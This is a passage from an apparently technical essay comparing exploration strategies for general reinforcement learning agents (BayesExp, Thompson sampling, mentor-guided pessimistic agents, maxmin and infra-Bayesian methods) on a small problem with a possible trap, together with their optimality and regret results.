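| Trap | Pays 0, and from then on both buttons pay 0 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The expected change is −0.054 under the fearful prior and +0.142 under the hopeful one, so a Bayesian agent never presses right with the fearful prior and does so immediately with the hopeful one. Pressing left reveals nothing, so the fearful agent's weights never change, and it loses 0.5 per step forever if the right button is the prize. The hopeful agent loses everything if the right button is a trap.

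### Exploring to learn

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis and Leike later revised, adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. The agent calculates how far it expects its posterior to move if it spends the next period learning as much as it can. If this expected change exceeds a threshold, the agent explores for that period. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward as usual. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

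Under the fearful prior, the agent has 1.16 bits of uncertainty about the three environments, all of which it could remove by pressing right and then left. This amount stays the same while the agent presses only left, so the threshold eventually falls below it. The agent then presses right, however likely it thinks a trap is.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of asymptotic optimality, the standard that such agents aim for. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. No deterministic policy can satisfy the strong version in all computable environments. BayesExp satisfies the weak version if the agent's horizon grows more slowly than time.

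An agent that explores at random can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, which is more likely to start exploring the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, as it is with the 1% discount. The paper leaves open whether any agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon.

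Optimism is a simpler rule. Among the environments that the data have not ruled out, the agent picks the one where it could achieve the highest value and acts as if that environment were the true one. In our problem, it presses right at the first step. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the result in its title for finite and compact classes. For deterministic environments, it also bounds the number of steps at which the agent does much worse than the best policy. Each time the agent does much worse than it expected, at least one environment is ruled out, so in a finite class this can happen only a limited number of times.

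### Thompson sampling beyond bandits

In bandit problems, Thompson sampling draws a new model every round. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) has the agent keep each draw for a whole horizon, until only a small share of the discounted future remains, because some policies succeed only if the agent follows them for long enough.

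With a cut-off of 1%, a horizon lasts 459 steps. Under the fearful prior, the agent draws the prize environment once in ten horizons, so it presses left for about 4,100 steps on average before it tries the right button.

The value of this agent converges to the best possible value in mean, for every environment in a countable class and every prior that gives each of them positive weight. The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with an environment $\rho$ that the agent draws late in its life. By then, the environments that still have noticeable weight agree about the results of the agent's own behaviour. The agent has a fixed chance of following the best policy for any one of them, so they must also agree about the results of one another's best policies. Writing $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ for the best policies in the two environments, we get

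$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu} \approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu} \le V_\rho^{\pi_\rho} \approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho}$$

The agent's policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy in the true environment. Convergence in mean still allows infinitely many bad decisions if they become rare. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent never stops making bad decisions, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

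Thompson sampling tries only policies that are best in some environment in our class. If we removed the environment where the button gives a prize, Thompson sampling would never press right, but BayesExp still would, to find out whether the button was a dud or a trap.

Exploring can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In an example from the same paper, the first of 1,001 options gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that considers each of the other 1,000 options equally likely to be the best stays with the first option and loses 1 unit of reward over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries the other options until it finds the best one and loses about 500 units.

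The prior still determines how long learning takes. If the class contains the Bayesian mixture, as the class behind the universal prior does, we can give the mixture a prior weight of 0.999. That weight never changes, so in 999 horizons out of 1,000 the agent acts exactly as an ordinary Bayesian agent would. With a dogmatic prior, it could correct its beliefs only in the remaining one.

### When exploration leads to low regret

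An agent in a trap can count as asymptotically optimal while its regret keeps growing. To get from asymptotic optimality to low regret, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\nu}_\nu\!\left[V^*_\nu(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\!\left[V^*_\nu(h_t)\right]\right| \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value still available after it. The formula compares the best and worst possible pasts, assuming the agent acts optimally from step $t$ onwards. In a recoverable environment, the difference goes to zero as $t$ grows. The trap fails this condition because after one press of the right button, the best available value is 0 instead of 0.5.

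An agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than time. This theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to predict the regret after a given number of steps.

The 1% discount meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose every mistake is followed by ten steps without reward. Those ten steps make up 9.6% of the discounted future at any time, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights proportional to $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, and the same ten steps make up 4.9% of the future at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. Under these weights, environments with finitely many states are recoverable if the agent can always get from any state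 to any other.

### The danger of trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for every possible event, including its own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it.

However many times an agent has tried a course of action, some computable environment matches the true one so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt can't rule this environment out, and would be far from optimal in it. To avoid this, the agent must keep trying everything that remains possible, including dangerous actions. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

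The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for weak asymptotic optimality. They add that BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling explore in this way even without the assumption. Thompson sampling does so because any course of action is best in at least one environment in the class of all computable environments.

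The theorem puts no limit on how long the destruction takes to happen, and exploration gets rarer with time, so an agent with a short life may avoid it. The theorem also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including those with imaginary rewards. If a designer can't exclude such environments, I find the argument convincing, and it makes the Bayesian agent's tendency to stop exploring look less like a defect.

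Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a familiar option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown option that may start giving a reward of 1 at some step or may never give any. With their prior and a 10% discount, trying the unknown option at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, which is less than the familiar option's 0.5, so the agent sensibly stops.

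### Asking a mentor

If exploration is dangerous, a mentor who knows the dangers can do it for the agent. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice and the result. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the limit the agent's value is at least that of the mentor's policy.

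Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor. It also collected more than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

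Mentee removes the danger of exploration but not that of a hopeful prior. When it doesn't ask its mentor, it acts like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so with the hopeful prior it may press the right button because it expects to gain.

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deals with both dangers. It selects environments in order of posterior weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a fixed number $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across these environments is highest.

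In our problem with the fearful prior, a $\beta$ of 0.95 keeps all three environments in the set. Pressing left is worth 0.5 in each of them, and pressing right is worth nothing in the trap, so the agent presses left. With the hopeful prior, the trap drops out, but the agent still presses left because the dud remains, and it won't risk losing 0.005 there for a possible gain of 0.5.

The agent decides whether to ask by drawing an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It asks if the drawn mentor's value in the drawn environment exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is zero. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the mentor always presses left and that the mentor always presses right, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. With the fearful prior, it asks with probability

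$$\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.0125$$

or about once in 80 steps. After one answer, it knows enough to stop asking. In larger problems, the probability of asking also goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter have no bound on the number of questions.

### What pessimism guarantees

In the limit, the pessimistic agent's value is at least the mentor's, and it may be higher. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time. The guarantee requires that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that true rewards never fall below some positive amount. (To apply it to our buttons, we have to read each reward of 0 as a very small one.)

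This guarantee alone would not keep the agent out of traps, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the same position. A second theorem covers events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu_E$ be an environment that copies the true one until $E$ happens and pays zero forever afterwards. If $w_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

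Until $E$ happens, the ratio of the copy's weight to the true environment's weight stays constant. The copy probably keeps enough weight to stay in the agent's set, by the same inequality that limited the fall of the true model's weight under Thompson sampling. While the copy is in the set, any policy that immediately causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

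The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. The class only has to contain the copy, and Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment up to a certain level of computational complexity. The copy works like the threat in a dogmatic prior, but here it protects the agent from whatever the mentor would avoid.

The smaller $w_E$ is, the closer $\beta$ must be to 1. If $w_E$ is 1/1000, $\beta$ must be 0.99999 to keep the probability below 1%. If $w_E$ is $2^{-100}$, $\beta$ must be within about $10^{-32}$ of 1. The agent then has to allow for an enormous number of unlikely environments and may have to ask the mentor about almost everything for a long time. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment and its copies gain weight before the agent takes over. No computer could come close to running the exact method unless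 the class is very simple.

Stronger guarantees are possible in small problems. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can have finite total regret in an environment with finitely many observable states, even if the environment contains traps. The result assumes that the mentor always has some chance of taking the best action, and that the agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there.

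### Planning for the worst case

Without a mentor, a designer can still avoid putting weights on the environments. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a rule for doing this, called maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. The agent represents its beliefs by a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. In our problem, the agent presses left, and neither prior affects its choice.

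Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to agents that learn. The agent can put ordinary weights on some possibilities and plan for the worst case over others. It also needs a new rule for updating, because applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set might lead it to abandon its own plan.

For example, suppose a light turns green or red with equal probability. After green, the agent can take 0.4 or make a bet that pays 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. After red, it receives 0 in A and 1 in B.

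| Plan after green | Expected reward in A | Expected reward in B | Worst case before the light | Worst case after green, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Before seeing the light, the agent plans to bet, because the reward after red would offset a loss in B. After green, Bayes' rule discards the red branch, and the agent decides not to bet. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the reward the agent would have received on the red branch in each environment as a constant, here 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The agent therefore still compares 0.5 with 0.2 and bets. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant doesn't affect any comparison, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

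Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built such an agent and tested it on two options that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. In the safe world, neither option carries a loss, but in the risky world the second option occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two worlds, while the Bayesian agent gave the risky one a probability of 1%.

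| | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds risky | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds risky | 39.6 | 0.4 |

If we treat these medians as typical losses, planning for the worst gives a lower expected loss once the risky world is more than about 6% likely. In the risky case, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior of 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, whose advantage is that it doesn't need that prior. The experiment contains no trap in the earlier sense, because an agent that has lost 1,000 can still switch to the other option.

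### Learning from incomplete descriptions

An agent that plans for the worst case over a fixed set may never learn anything. The newer results use many sets, one for each hypothesis. A hypothesis might be that an option's average reward is at least 0.6, with no restriction on how the rewards vary. In each round, outcomes can follow any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and that distribution can depend on everything the agent has done. The environment can therefore be far too complicated for the agent to describe exactly.

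Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure regret against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees:

$$T \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \text{expected total reward over } T \text{ rounds}$$

where $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows after action $a$. This is an easier standard than the best choice in hindsight. With states that change within an episode, the hindsight standard can lead to a regret that is exponential in the episode's length, whatever the agent does.

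Kosoy introduced the bandit version of this problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for hypotheses made of linear constraints. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound from quadratic to linear in the number of unknown parameters. For repeated episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they proved a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, this is still about 0.45 per episode after a million episodes, when an episode's total reward is around 1, so the bound is informative only for very long runs.

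Their method also takes too much computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient method for the special case where the options and outcomes are points in two balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The agent keeps a region of average outcomes that it believes nature can produce. It picks the option with the best worst case over this region and plays it until the average result is clearly outside the region. Then it enlarges the region and chooses again. The region starts small, so an unfamiliar option looks attractive until the results show how bad that option can be. The agent therefore assumes that a favorable hypothesis is true, but plans for the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows.

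The regret of this method is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, and no method can improve on that rate. But small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart instead of a ball, even finding the best option for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also have an example in which this planning step is easy but learning is still hard.

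### Is this too cautious?

An example from Aryal and colleagues supports the charge. The first of two options has an average reward between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and the averages may change at any time. Their agent always picks the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. If the first option averages 0.7 for a thousand rounds while the second averages 0.4, the agent still doesn't switch, so it averages 0.3 less per round than it could. They defend this by arguing that an adversary might lower the first option's reward as soon as the agent chose it.

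Appel and Kosoy reply that low regret on every hypothesis in a rich class rules out such stubbornness. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the first option always averages 0.7. If that hypothesis is true, the agent has to end up with about 0.7 per round. If an adversary later lowers the reward, the hypothesis is false, but the agent still has the guarantee of 0.4. The excessive caution comes from giving the agent only one vague hypothesis.

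I think this answers the objection for problems without lasting damage, but not for traps. To have low regret if the right button is the prize, the agent must press it at some point, and doing so may trap it. The regret bounds don't prevent this. In the bandit setting, a hypothesis that allows for the trap must also allow the left button to give a reward of 0, because it does so after a wrong press. The hypothesis therefore guarantees only a reward of 0, so an agent that receives nothing has no regret. The version with episodes has the same limitation, except that each new episode releases the agent.

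### The remedies on the small problem

The table gives the long-run reward per step for each kind of agent. The maxmin agent considers only the three environments and plans for the worst of them.

| Agent | Prize | Dud | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the fearful prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian with the hopeful prior | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BayesExp, optimism or Thompson sampling | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
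| Maxmin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic, with a mentor who always presses left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic, with a mentor who knows the right button | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With either prior, the exploring agents get the same outcome as the hopeful Bayesian, and the maxmin agent gets the same outcome as the fearful one. Only the well-informed mentor improves on both, by supplying knowledge the agent could not have gained safely. As with the two doors, no rule for choosing actions can replace that knowledge.

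If wrong actions can be undone, exploration is the best choice, and Thompson sampling usually wastes less effort than BayesExp because it tests only what might be worth doing. If they can't be undone, it is worth going to considerable effort to provide a mentor, as long as the mentor can be trusted to avoid irreversible mistakes.

A designer who uses maxmin has to choose the set of environments as carefully as a prior. Adding an environment with a weight of one in a million would hardly affect a Bayesian agent. But if we add an environment in which the left button is the trap to the maxmin agent's set, both buttons have a worst case of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

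The designer may also be able to change the environment. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are survivable. If an engineer can make sure that the left button keeps working whatever the right one does, the right button can no longer trap the agent. Trying it then loses at most 0.005, and a Bayesian agent with either prior would try it at once.
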